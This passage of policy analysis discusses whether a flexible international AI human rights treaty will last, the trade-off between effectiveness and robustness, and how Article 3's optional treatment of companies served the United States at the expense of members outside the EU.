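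It is also uncertain whether flexible agreements last. In the theoretical model of environmental agreements, broad, shallow agreements tend to be short-lived and narrow, deep ones long-lived, though the model concerns shared goods such as a stable climate and may not apply to a human rights treaty. Hoxtell sees a trade-off between effectiveness and what he calls robustness, the ability to survive political and technical change. He thinks the choices on companies and national security made the treaty somewhat more robust but less effective. He also expects uneven results, with small states lacking the money for proper oversight and some large ones doing the minimum.

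The strongest objection is that members gave up more than they needed to once states could choose their obligations. The United States needed a way to avoid applying detailed rules to its companies, and Article 3 provided one. Stricter optional rules for companies, including a right to human review, would not have bound the United States. Non-members are not solely to blame for the absence of these rules, because many EU governments also preferred a light text and had the AI Act to fall back on. People in the 19 members outside the EU lost the most, because optional rules could have given their governments a common standard to adopt. A protocol could still create these optional rules, and the United States would not have to join it.
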